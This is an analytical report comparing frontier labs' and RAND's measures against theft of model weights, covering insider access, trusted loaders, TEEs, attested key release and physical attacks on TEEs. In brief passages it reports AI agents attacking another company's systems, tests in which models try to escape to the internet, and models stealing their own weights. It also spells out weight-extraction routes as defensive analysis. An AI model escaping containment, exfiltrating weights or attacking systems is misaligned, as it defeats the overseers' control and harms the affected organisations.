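RAND's scale ranks operations carried out by people and organisations. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has devoted much of its published security work to attacks by its own models, which the scale was not built for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI tests this arrangement by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through security boundaries.

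Barriers of this kind would probably also hinder a human thief, who would have to move the weights across the same boundary. But the tests are a limited guide to human theft because they start with a model inside the research environment, whereas an engineer may start with a valid account and a spy may start in the building. After release, OpenAI also relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system, neither of which shows that the serving machines could withstand a person trying to copy the weights.

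Google likewise says that its security measures help prevent a model from stealing its own weights. It uses RAND's framework as the best available reference for risks from misaligned models and automated AI research, while acknowledging that RAND did not design the framework specifically for those risks.

### Are the levels comparable?

Google cites RAND's levels but adopts only their "security goals and principles", not the concrete measures. RAND itself says that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and it expects security teams to adapt them.

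However, RAND also describes each list as the estimated minimum for a system that meets the goal. A developer may find a different way to stop the same attackers, but it then needs evidence that its measures work beyond citing the level.

At level 3, for example, RAND's list includes approval by several people, software interfaces that make weights hard to copy, routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorised devices, and two independent layers of security. Google says its level 3 "may include" the measures in 2+ and others that prevent unilateral access, strengthen infrastructure and prevent data theft. A company could fit Google's description without sweeping its premises or adding a second independent layer. It might have good substitutes, but an outsider could not tell from the level number.

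A model that helps a beginner make a biological weapon allows a fairer comparison, because all three companies have a threshold for roughly this danger. Such a model would require ASL-3 at Anthropic under the 2025 policy, level 2+ at Google and the High practices at OpenAI. Anthropic and Google have similar aims despite their different level numbers, since both go beyond SL2 but don't adopt everything in SL3. OpenAI may have the same attackers in mind, but it doesn't say so in its requirements.

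Much of the remaining uncertainty concerns OC3, RAND's category for crime syndicates and insiders. RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either requires a similar investment, even though the measures overlap only partly. Its SL3 list contains the measures needed against both. Anthropic separates the two by excluding insiders with access to the relevant systems. Google's 2+ includes insiders in general terms, but Google does not say how much access they might have.

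RAND describes a system at SL3 as one that can "likely thwart" its attackers, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected", and Google's levels are "generally aligned" with RAND's. None of these phrases specifies how often an attack may succeed, so they don't set a common standard for adequate protection.

### An engineer who can request access

An engineer who repairs inference servers might have no permanent access to a node that holds model weights, but be able to request it for a few hours when something breaks. She could then use a real fault as an opportunity to copy the weights.

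| Document and level | Claim to stop her | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, SL2 | No | Insiders are outside the threat model |
| RAND, SL3 | Yes, as a likely outcome | Disgruntled employees belong to OC3 |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 in 2025 | No | She is a sophisticated insider |
| Google, level 2+ | Uncertain | It addresses insider threats but does not specify their access |
| Google, level 3 | Yes, as a goal | It follows the goal of SL3 and may include measures against unilateral access |
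| OpenAI, High | Uncertain | It covers internal adversaries, but extra approval is optional |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Uncertain | It lists multi-party approval and monitoring but promises no particular result |

Google also says, in its discussion of deployment safeguards, that background checks and access restrictions are currently enough to deal with "insider misuse". This refers to staff who misuse a model's dangerous capabilities, so it does not settle the case of the engineer, who wants to steal the model.

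Anthropic excludes her from the attackers it promises to stop, but its two-party control could still stop her. The control applies to exactly the kind of request she would make, and requires her to give a reason and get a second person's approval. However, her reason is genuine, so a conscientious colleague might well approve the request.

Anthropic has another reason to keep that control, because a criminal gang that took over the engineer's account could make the same request, and ASL-3 is meant to stop such gangs. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them. Anthropic requires a physical security key for such requests, which makes impersonation harder, but its servers must still withstand much of what a sophisticated insider could do.

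If a foreign intelligence agency has recruited her, the theft becomes part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, and RAND would no longer consider SL3 sufficient. Anthropic's 2025 standard explicitly excludes insiders whom a state has compromised. Google recommends level 4 only for a model that could fully automate its AI research teams, so it would not recommend that level even for a model that greatly assisted cyber attacks.

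## Which machines hold decrypted weights, and how are they isolated?

An engineer who can log in to an inference server can copy the weights only if something on that server lets her read them. On an ordinary server, many components could do so, including the program that schedules requests, the libraries it depends on, the operating system, the accelerator's driver and the hypervisor. A flaw in any of these might be enough to let a thief steal the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND all describe boundaries around the decrypted weights, but these differ greatly in size. Anthropic wants to enclose little more than one small program and an accelerator, while the main boundary that OpenAI describes for its research clusters surrounds a whole network.

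### Anthropic's trusted loader

Some accelerators did not fully support confidential computing in 2025, so Anthropic could not rely on every chip to protect the weights by itself. The company plans to split the inference server in two. Most of the serving software stays on an "untrusted" side, where engineers can change it often. The trusted loader runs in a separate virtual machine, and the hypervisor isolates the two sides from each other.

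The loader presents itself to the serving software as a "virtual accelerator". The serving software sends it work much as it would send work to a real chip, but only the loader handles decrypted data. The system would work as follows:

1. The loader's virtual machine starts and proves to a key server which code it is running, and the key server releases the decryption key.
2. The loader receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them and sends them to the accelerator.
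3. The serving software forwards a user's encrypted prompt and asks the loader to run a program on the accelerator.
4. The loader checks that Anthropic's build server has signed the program, and refuses to run it otherwise.
5. The loader decrypts the prompt, runs the program on the accelerator, encrypts the result and returns it.

A program here means instructions for the accelerator, such as the multiplications that make up one pass through a model. Without the signature check, an attacker who controlled the serving software could use ordinary arithmetic to read out the weights. Much of a language model's work is multiplying a table of weights, W, by a list of numbers, x, that depends on the prompt. If x has a 1 in third place and 0 everywhere else, Wx is the third column of W. An attacker who could choose x freely and see each product could copy the whole table with one multiplication per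 column.

Anthropic's build server signs only code that several engineers have reviewed. The reviewers have to look for code that exposes weights indirectly, as well as code that copies them outright. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position, which a thief could call repeatedly to copy them all. It adds that an engineer could extract the weights by running the model with their own choice of loss function (a measure of the model's error).

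The loader does not depend on the details of any model's architecture, so Anthropic should not have to rewrite it for each new model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the same about a similar loader in their reference design. A small program that rarely changes is much easier to review than serving software that engineers update constantly.

Anthropic says that if the loader runs correctly, the system meets its confidentiality requirements "no matter what the rest of the system does". In the version Anthropic was building, that condition depends on its cloud providers keeping the hypervisor secure. The ideal version would keep the loader in encrypted memory that even a malicious hypervisor could not read. Without that protection, an intruder who broke out of the untrusted virtual machine into the hypervisor could read the loader's memory, including any weights or keys in it. For now, the trust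 boundary has to include the provider's hypervisor and the staff who can change it.

An attacker who controlled the build server could sign a program that returned the weights, even though the server itself never holds them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment "an extremely fruitful target" for supply chain attacks. They cite a 2016 conference talk showing that build tools for secure enclaves (another name for TEEs) were downloaded from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have inserted malicious code into them.

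An attacker who took over only the untrusted side could interrupt the service and perhaps run the model on their own prompts, but could not read the weights without finding a second flaw. Anthropic says it may later require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, before the loader runs the model. This check could also stop an intruder from sending the loader unscreened prompts.

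### Three ways to include an accelerator in a TEE

TEEs are well established on ordinary processors, but an accelerator is a separate device, and the weights have to be sent to it. Accelerators also have debugging features, such as memory dumps and performance counters, that could reveal what a TEE is meant to hide. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to deal with these problems.

The first is to use an accelerator with its own TEE. The chip decrypts the weights, keeps them in its private memory, turns off debugging features and encrypts everything it sends out. If only the accelerator can obtain the key, the boundary contains little besides the chip, its firmware and the program it runs. If a TEE on the processor has to decrypt the weights first, that TEE's code is inside the boundary too.

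A flaw in the accelerator could still expose the weights, even if the rest of the server worked perfectly. It might let an attacker read protected memory from the host, turn the debugging features back on, or load another program that reads the weights from inside the chip.

The second way is to connect a TEE on the processor, called a CPU enclave, to an accelerator that has no TEE. Features in the processor or hypervisor let only the enclave reach the accelerator. For example, they can reserve certain processor cores for the enclave, or set aside accelerator memory that the enclave can write to but not read back. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight" because data passes between the two devices unencrypted. The approach may be open to side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. The accelerator also needs memory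 protection and a way to disable its debugging features, because the enclave does not protect data on the accelerator.

The third way is to treat an entire virtual machine as the TEE, with the accelerator attached to it. The accelerator needs no special arrangement, so this is the most convenient choice for a developer with a lot of existing serving software. But the TEE then includes the operating system and every service running on it, so a flaw in something like a logging service could be as damaging as one in the code that decrypts the weights.

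Anthropic's loader is closest to this third arrangement, except that most of the serving software runs in another virtual machine. This gives Anthropic a small boundary with existing accelerators, but doesn't protect against the hypervisor. Anthropic encourages chip designers to add confidential computing, and says that a hardware root of trust attached to the accelerator would significantly reduce how much of the system it has to trust.

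Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a stronger attacker in their reference design than Anthropic can assume in its interim version. This attacker may control every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE, including the host on which the TEE runs. The enclave can communicate only through one predefined tunnel to that host, so an attacker who controls the host could tamper with everything the enclave receives. The attacker could then get in through even routine code for looking up an internet address or contacting the key management service.

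Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise developers to start with an empty software image and add only what the loader needs. This is hard for machine learning, because they count core libraries such as PyTorch among the software whose flaws would endanger the enclave. RAND doubts that popular machine learning platforms would pass the strict software review it recommends at SL4, because they depend on so much other code. A developer would have to put great effort into securing such a platform or building its own.

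The three arrangements also treat the accelerator as a single device, so a developer who splits a model across several accelerators would have to separately protect the results that pass between them.

### RAND's advice on copies and machines

Even a perfect loader protects only the copies of the weights that pass through it, so a thief could steal a forgotten copy from a research server without attacking the loader. RAND therefore gives as much attention to the number and location of copies as to the software that handles each one.

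At SL2, RAND recommends keeping weights only on servers, never on laptops, and centralising all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. It calls centralisation critical because many other controls depend on it. The detailed version of the advice is looser and allows untracked copies on the developer's internal network, as long as every copy meets the same security requirements. The developer must either prevent copies that break the rules or search for them regularly.

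At SL3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed locations, and employees cannot simply make another copy. The developer may still keep separate copies for training, research and production. RAND also recommends dedicated machines for the weights and for information critical to their security, such as encryption keys. These machines should not run less secure applications, and the developer should not share them with other organisations, which is common in the cloud.

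Hardened interfaces also begin at SL3. Under this advice, no employee can read the weights directly, and RAND offers three alternatives:

- a service that the security team has certified as difficult to abuse for extracting weights
- an environment in which staff can run any code they like, but which limits the total output
- a computer or network with no outside connections, in a room that nobody can enter or leave with an electronic storage device

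The first alternative suits public serving best. The interface could accept only text and return only the model's output. For researchers who adjust a model, RAND suggests two further functions, neither of which has to return a weight. One takes numerical inputs and returns the results of the model's final layer, and the other carries the error signals used in training back through the model. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows meet none of the three alternatives. For example, popular software for debugging models and studying how they work doesn't qualify because it provides full access.

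At SL4, RAND recommends isolated storage in "protected setups", which are physically separate from the outside world and have a few carefully defined connections to it. Each connection should go through simple, specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. A protected setup can be a single device, in which case this hardware separates the weights from everything else. It can also be a whole data centre, where an intruder who gets into one machine is already past the hardware and the developer has to rely on its other defences.

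RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these requirements, though a more specialised service might. It also recommends testing the isolation continuously at SL4. In one test, software inside the protected setup tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet. In another, a team starts on the server that stores the weights and searches for a way to get information out.

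RAND also first includes confidential computing at SL4, on the condition that the TEE resists physical attacks and runs only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet protect against physical attacks. Anthropic's loader follows the advice on signed code, but it would not meet the condition on physical attacks while Anthropic depended on its cloud providers to protect against them.

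SL5 exempts production systems from complete network isolation. For these systems, RAND suggests developing devices that resemble hardware security modules, the sealed units that companies use to protect signing keys, but with an interface designed for machine learning. Such a device would answer requests without releasing the weights. Anthropic wants its loader to do the same in software.

RAND's online table of controls also recommends isolating weight storage, but doesn't assign that measure to a security level. It recommends regular backups too, which protect against losing a model. But each backup is another copy that could be stolen, so it needs the same isolation as the original.

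RAND has continued to work on the subject since 2024. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) lists a talk by a RAND researcher on a "RAND SL3 Standard".

### The SL5 Task Force's weight enclaves

A separate group, the SL5 Task Force, has drafted a standard for the hardest level of RAND's scale. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group describes itself as a project within a non-profit organisation that works with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, data centre operators and chip suppliers. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), as updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls for developers to achieve by 2028 or 2029.

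The draft's *Security architecture* places the weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated areas within a network that itself has no external connections. An enclave contains only the software it needs and runs only specifically approved code. It must stay within a single facility, and a physical limit on its bandwidth is supposed to prevent theft even if the other defences fail. If a transfer between enclaves exceeds that limit, staff must carry the data on encrypted storage devices.

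These enclaves are much larger than the ones that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, which are protected areas of a single machine. *Open questions* leaves unresolved whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. A rack would put far fewer people and machines next to the weights than a building would. If the network literally has no external connections, it cannot answer requests over the internet, so the design suits training and internal research better than a public chat service.

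### OpenAI's networks and tenants

In May 2024, OpenAI was more cautious about complete isolation. It argued that "airgap", the usual word for separating a system from every outside network, is too vague for AI services, which need connections. Even an offline computer needs some way for administrators to reach it. OpenAI therefore preferred a more flexible separation from untrusted networks. The management network, which staff use to run the machines, would need careful design to provide the same protection. Otherwise, an intruder could use it to bypass the defenses on user requests.

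OpenAI proposed isolation between tenants (the customers who share a cloud provider's infrastructure) that would hold even if the provider's own technology or operations had a weakness. It also raised the possibility of remote "kill switches" that could disconnect a data centre or wipe its data in a physical emergency.

Inside these network barriers, the GPU would form a smaller boundary. OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU and letting developers encrypt them for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs. An attacker who took over the host or its storage would then get only encrypted weights. OpenAI cautioned that confidential computing on CPUs had suffered from vulnerabilities and that the GPU versions should not be expected to be flawless. The network barriers would limit the risk from such flaws, because only an attacker who could already reach the GPU could exploit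 them.

A month later, OpenAI described research clusters that already used more conventional controls. Kubernetes ran each job in one or more containers, which are packages of software that normally share their host machine's operating system. Admission policies checked each container before it started and limited its privileges and network access. Private links connected the clusters to cloud services, including the storage that held research weights, and reduced exposure to the internet. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, which adds a layer of isolation between a container and the host's operating system.

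These controls protect the stored weights and the machines, but OpenAI describes no barrier between a research job and the weights it has loaded. gVisor makes it harder for code to escape from a container, but it doesn't protect weights inside the same container. An attacker who took over a job with permission to use the weights could probably read them immediately, but would then have to get them past the controls on outgoing traffic. OpenAI may give research jobs this access because its researchers need to examine and change the models they work on. Production servers have less need to do this, so a small loader is more practical there.

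### The hardening of August 2026

OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research environments in August 2026, after its own AI agents attacked another company's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was introducing isolated testing environments and restricted network access for more capable models. It also listed "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", but did not describe them or say where the weights would be decrypted.

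On 18 August, OpenAI gave more detail about the stronger isolation it now requires for untrusted code. Such code must run in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. This includes code written by a model and software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. OpenAI had also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody needs them.

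OpenAI's new network controls separate higher-risk jobs from the internet. They are designed so that compromising one job or supporting service would not be enough to gain unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. This resembles RAND's advice to use two independent layers at SL3, but RAND's test is stricter because each layer should remain secure even if all the others have failed completely.

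A sandbox of this kind isolates untrusted code, whereas Anthropic's loader isolates the weights. The sandbox helps protect weights on other machines, because an intruder has to escape it and then cross the network to reach them. It helps less if the compromised job already has the weights in its memory, because the first flaw the intruder exploits is enough to read them. Network controls can then only stop the intruder from sending the weights out.

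OpenAI required the strictest protections for jobs involving Astra or its cyber models, many of which were still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* likewise describes a restructuring of research infrastructure. Both outlets relayed OpenAI's own announcement, so they confirm what the company claimed but not that the new barriers work. OpenAI says it applies security measures in both research and deployment, but none of the changes it lists shows how it isolates the machines that run ChatGPT.

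### What a single flaw would expose

The isolation boundaries that enclose the least software were all proposals or unfinished systems when their designers described them. The controls that OpenAI said it was already using enclose far more.

| Boundary | Status and setting | What is inside with the weights | A flaw that would expose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trusted loader | In development; production serving | Loader, its virtual machine, hypervisor, accelerator and signed programs | An escape into the hypervisor, or a signed program that returns weights |
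| TEE on the accelerator | Proposed; production serving | Chip, firmware and its program; in one version, also a TEE on the processor | Firmware that lets an attacker turn debugging back on |
| CPU enclave bridged to the accelerator | Proposed; production serving | Enclave, accelerator and the link between them | A side channel on the unencrypted link |
| Whole virtual machine as the TEE | Proposed; production serving | Operating system, all its services and the accelerator | A vulnerable service of any kind |
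| RAND's dedicated machines and interfaces, SL3 | Recommended; all copies | Dedicated servers and the code behind the interface | A function that reveals a little of the weights on each call |
| SL5 Task Force's weight enclave | Proposed; AI infrastructure in general | Approved software and equipment in one facility | Malicious code that someone approved by mistake |
| OpenAI's research clusters | In operation in 2024, hardened in 2026 | Research jobs that have loaded weights, and their host machines | A compromised job with permission to use the weights |

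Most of these flaws would expose the weights without sending them out of the building, so a thief might still have to get past the controls on outgoing data. The number of possible flaws also differs enormously between the rows. A team of engineers can review a small loader line by line, but nobody can review a complete operating system and all its services that way.

A small boundary helps most against attacks that arrive in a prompt. In Anthropic's plan, code outside the loader handles prompts, so a flaw in that code might expose users' conversations but would not by itself expose the weights. If the developer instead puts all the serving software in one large TEE, the same flaw could give the attacker control of a program that can read the weights. The TEE's hardware would not prevent this, because it would treat the compromised program as part of the approved system.

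## What must a machine prove before it receives the key to the weights?

A small loader protects the weights only if no other program can get the key that decrypts them. The developer can't hide the key in the loader because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, the loader's software is normally not secret, and anyone with a copy could extract the key. The key therefore has to come from outside after the loader starts, and the key management service (KMS) has to distinguish the real loader from an altered copy.

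RAND recommends encryption of at least 256 bits from SL2 upwards, and a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long. A thief who had already copied the encrypted file from cloud storage would need only those 32 bytes to read terabytes of weights. A cap on the volume of outgoing data would not stop the theft of a key this small.

### The key release protocol

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a data key encrypts the weights, and the KMS holds a second key that unwraps the data key. The release then works as follows:

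1. The machine starts, and measured boot records a hash of each layer of software, including the loader.
2. The loader creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and the private key stays inside the TEE.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains both the hashes and the public key.
4. The loader sends the attestation and the wrapped data key to the KMS over an encrypted connection.
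5. The KMS checks the hardware's signature and compares the hashes with the approved ones in its policy.
6. If they match, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the loader's public key and sends it back.
7. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The public key prevents an attacker from using a copied attestation to get the key to the weights. An attacker who controls the host can copy an attestation in transit and resend it to the KMS. But the KMS will encrypt its reply with the public key in that attestation, and the attacker can't decrypt it without the matching private key. The attacker also can't substitute a different public key, because the hardware signed the key and the hashes together and any change would invalidate the signature.

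The connection to the KMS also needs protection, because it passes through untrusted programs on the host, outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the loader's encryption software could let an attacker on the host intercept this traffic, an attack they call potentially devastating. Encrypting the data key with the loader's public key limits the damage, because the data key would stay encrypted even if an attacker could read the traffic.

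All of this depends on the KMS checking attestations correctly. If it validates the signature carelessly, an attacker could replace the loader with a malicious program and still pass. An attacker who stole the private key that signs attestations could also forge them. Processors have had similar flaws. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google discovered in February 2025 that AMD processors used an insecure hash when validating signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a chip. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode underneath SEV-SNP, AMD's TEE for virtual machines.

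The KMS should also check that the loader is not running in debug mode, which some TEEs have and which lets an operator watch the program from outside. If the KMS releases the key to a loader in debug mode, an attacker can run genuine code and read the weights as it decrypts them.

### A genuine loader and an altered one

Suppose the approved loader contains the line `debug = off` and has a hash beginning `4c91e7`, as in the earlier example. The developer puts that hash in the KMS policy. When a new inference server starts, the hardware measures the loader, gets the same hash, and signs it together with the loader's new public key. The KMS finds a valid signature and an approved hash, so it sends back the encrypted data key. The loader fetches the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them.

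If an intruder changes the line to `debug = on` and restarts the machine, the genuine hardware still signs an accurate attestation, but the hash in it now begins `b20f3d`. The KMS doesn't find that hash in its policy, so it refuses to release the key. The intruder could edit the attestation to read `4c91e7`, but the signature would no longer match. The intruder still has the encrypted file and a server that can run the model, but can't decrypt the file without the key.

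The refusal means only that the KMS detected a change in the code. An engineer who fixed a spelling mistake in the loader would get the same refusal, so somebody has to update the policy for every legitimate new version.

That person also needs to know that the new hash belongs to the code the engineers reviewed. Engineers review source code, but the hash identifies the file that a build server produces from it, and a compromised server could add something during the build. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a fully reproducible build, in which anyone building from the same source code gets an identical file. Two parties can then build the loader separately and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the final packaging, or the hashes will differ even without tampering. If a developer cannot manage this, it can use analysis tools to compare the finished program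 with its source, or adopt a loader that a third party has built and checked.

### An administrator who edits the policy

An attacker can avoid the attestation by changing the rule that requires it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a developer that uses Amazon's cloud, AWS, for its storage and its KMS. The attacker takes over the developer's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and identifies the key that protects them. With "a simple policy edit", the attacker gives their own account permission to decrypt, then sends the KMS a decryption request.

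This attack can succeed even if the TEE and the loader work correctly, because the KMS is following a policy that now permits something the developer never intended. Anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the weights, even if the policy doesn't currently name them. A developer that counts only the people with permission to decrypt will therefore underestimate how many people an attacker could usefully bribe or impersonate.

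The attacker could also make a less conspicuous edit. In the example above, they could add `b20f3d` to the list of approved hashes, which might look like a routine software update and would let the altered loader pass every check.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights, which would help to trace a theft, though perhaps only afterwards. For especially dangerous models with few users, they suggest keeping the KMS offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. This can be practical because a server that keeps the weights in its accelerators for weeks needs the key only when it starts. It would suit a large public service less well, since some server in a big fleet is probably always restarting.

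### Three places to put the KMS

How much damage an administrator can do depends partly on where the KMS runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places.

| Location of the KMS | Main advantage | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own service | Some providers already support rules based on attestations | The provider, its staff and the administrators of the developer's cloud account |
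| A machine that the developer runs | Someone who takes over the cloud account cannot edit the policy | The developer's own KMS software, the people who run it and the connection to the TEE |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the protected area | The TEE's hardware, the KMS code and whoever approves that code |

The cloud provider's key management service is the easiest to use, but it undermines one of the reasons for using confidential computing, which is to hide the weights from the company that owns the servers. That company has physical and network access to the service, so it could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights, as could an attacker who had compromised the company.

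Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a self-hosted KMS eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. This is true if the attacker controls only the cloud account, but a self-hosted KMS still has administrators who could be bribed or hacked. The developer also has the difficult job of protecting the keys at least as well as a large cloud company would and writing software that validates attestations correctly. If the KMS is outside the cloud where the model runs, the two may have to communicate over the internet.

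A KMS inside the TEE removes that external connection. If its rules are part of the code that the hardware measures, an administrator can't change them undetected, because the hash would change too. But the developer still has to build the KMS, and some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest leaving the TEE on permanently and keeping the key in its encrypted memory, which they admit brings further complications. An obvious one is that a power cut could destroy the key.

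### Why RAND's upper levels keep the key inside the TEE

RAND asks for stronger key protection against more capable attackers. At SL2, a developer should keep its keys in a KMS and require authentication to use them. At SL3, it should store them on machines dedicated to that kind of work. At SL4, RAND adds confidential computing, and the TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights and be the only place that stores it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that this effectively requires a KMS inside the TEE.

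RAND's general advice for SL4 is to enforce critical security rules in hardware rather than rely on software assurances. A stricter policy on an ordinary cloud KMS would therefore not be enough, because the policy is a software rule that someone has permission to change. The intelligence agencies that SL4 is meant to stop could recruit that person or take over their account.

The condition is hard to reconcile with serving a model to the public. A popular model runs on many servers, each of which needs to decrypt the weights. If only one TEE may store the key, the others can't use the same encrypted file. The developer could encrypt a separate copy for each TEE, or let one TEE pass the key to another after checking its attestation, though passing the key would require a looser reading of "only within the TEE". RAND doesn't choose between these options, but it lists copying weights between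 devices among the unsolved questions for SL5. At that level, it wants the weights, as well as their keys, to exist only inside specialised hardware.

SL5 also rules out any way to recover a lost key, so losing the key means losing the data it protects. The rule prevents an attacker from abusing a recovery procedure, but a company might hesitate to accept it for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

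Attested key release does not protect the model before it is first encrypted, and training usually leaves an unencrypted copy on the developer's own machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest hardening the servers that finish and encrypt the model, then destroying the unencrypted version. They also describe a more ambitious alternative, which is to train the model inside a TEE so that even its developer never has direct access to the weights. They think this may suit SL4 and SL5 but leave its design to others.

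### Old loaders that still pass

A loader can be genuine and approved but still unsafe. Suppose a year after releasing the loader with hash `4c91e7`, the developer finds a bug that lets an attacker run code inside it. They fix the bug and approve a new version, but leave the old hash in the KMS policy so that servers awaiting the update can still restart.

An attacker who controls one machine can now install the old loader. The hardware reports `4c91e7`, the KMS finds it in the policy, and the loader receives the key. The attacker then exploits the bug, which may already be public, and reads the weights from inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack and say its effects could be devastating.

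The remedy is to remove the old hash, but if the developer does so immediately, any server that restarts before its update will be unable to load the model. Waiting until every server has the new version leaves the attack possible in the meantime. A company with thousands of servers will be tempted to wait, but the best time to attack is just after it announces the bug.

Removing the hash also can't take back a key that has already leaked. The developer would have to encrypt the weights again with a new data key, and a thief who kept the old encrypted file could still open it with the old key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against using one KMS key for too many copies of a model, so that a single leak exposes less. They add that weights, unlike most smaller secrets, are large enough to exceed the amount of data that some ciphers can safely encrypt with one key.

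### Should the proof cover the code or the chip?

Anthropic and OpenAI both want a machine to pass checks before it can decrypt weights, but they emphasise different checks. Anthropic's plan focuses mainly on the code the machine runs. A key server can use the hash reported by the machine's trusted platform module (TPM) to establish that the trusted loader is isolated as expected, runs signed and reviewed code, and has its debugging features off. Anthropic says the decision about which environments to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver".

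In its 2024 proposals, OpenAI put more emphasis on the GPU. It wanted each GPU to have a unique cryptographic identity and to prove that it was authentic and unmodified. A developer could then encrypt the weights so that only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them, which would prevent a thief from running a stolen copy on other GPUs.

Neither kind of proof replaces the other. An authorised GPU could run a program that copies the weights out unless the proof also covers the program, and a thief could run approved code on a machine in their own office unless the proof also covers the machine's identity or location. A KMS could require both, and neither company's account rules this out.

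Anthropic acknowledges that its proof depends on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre until the company can keep the loader in encrypted memory. The TPM can't replace that security. If a technician attached a probe to a running server, the software that the TPM had measured would not change, so the hash would stay the same.

A developer can get some assurance about a provider from contracts and audits. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the example of Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its cloud servers. Amazon designed it to prevent its own operators from accessing customers' data and guarantees this in its service terms. The security company NCC Group has reviewed the claim. This is useful evidence that Amazon's staff can't access the data, but a contract will not deter an intelligence agency.

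Anthropic is also exploring letting other organisations validate the trusted code and run their own key servers. It says this could strengthen confidentiality for each piece of data. If the weights required keys from two organisations, an attacker who took over one administrator's account could no longer release them alone. Anthropic has not committed to building this.

RAND's position is the most demanding because it covers the code, the key and the hardware. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights. RAND thought it feasible in the near term, but in mid-2024 also described it as "not production-ready".

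### Has anyone put this into production?

A developer can buy most of the necessary parts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell TEEs, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and some cloud KMS products can already restrict decryption to a TEE with an approved attestation. It is less clear what the AI companies have done with these products. In June 2025, Anthropic described its own system as early work. In August 2026, OpenAI referred to "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", which could mean attested key release or something much simpler.

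OpenAI's own inference chip would be an obvious place to add the GPU identities the company proposed in 2024. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip, Jalapeño, with the semiconductor company Broadcom on 24 June. OpenAI says it designed the chip from scratch for language models and plans to start deploying it by the end of 2026. By the time of the announcement, samples were running models in the laboratory, including GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark.

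OpenAI discusses the chip's speed, energy use and cost in the announcement but does not mention attestation or weight encryption. This is only weak evidence that the chip lacks them, since a company launching a product has little reason to explain how it manages keys. The technical report OpenAI promised is about performance, so it may not settle the question either.

OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a team that works on key management and trusted hardware, "from boot measurements to GPU confidential computation". The successful applicant would help design secure chips and deploy systems that use TPMs, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and the TEEs made by Intel and AMD. OpenAI evidently still takes the ideas in its 2024 post seriously. But an employer may advertise a job before the work has begun, so the advertisement doesn't show that any of this hardware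 protects the weights behind ChatGPT.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

Attested key release assumes that an attacker can't read a TEE's memory or forge its attestations. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that broke these assumptions on widely used server processors. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard.

| Attack | Type of memory | TEEs affected | Cost of equipment |
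|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Up to about $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Less than €50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, which is newer | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP | Less than $1,000 |

SGX protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) attributes WireTap to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM to a team from KU Leuven and Birmingham. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says that these two DDR4 attacks on SGX were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. The TEE.fail attack extended the method to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues also report an attack on AMD's Zen 5 server processors and say that their results affect nearly all commercially available server TEEs.

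Chuang and colleagues built their attack equipment at surprisingly low cost from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000, which encouraged people to treat physical attacks as something only specialised laboratories could carry out.

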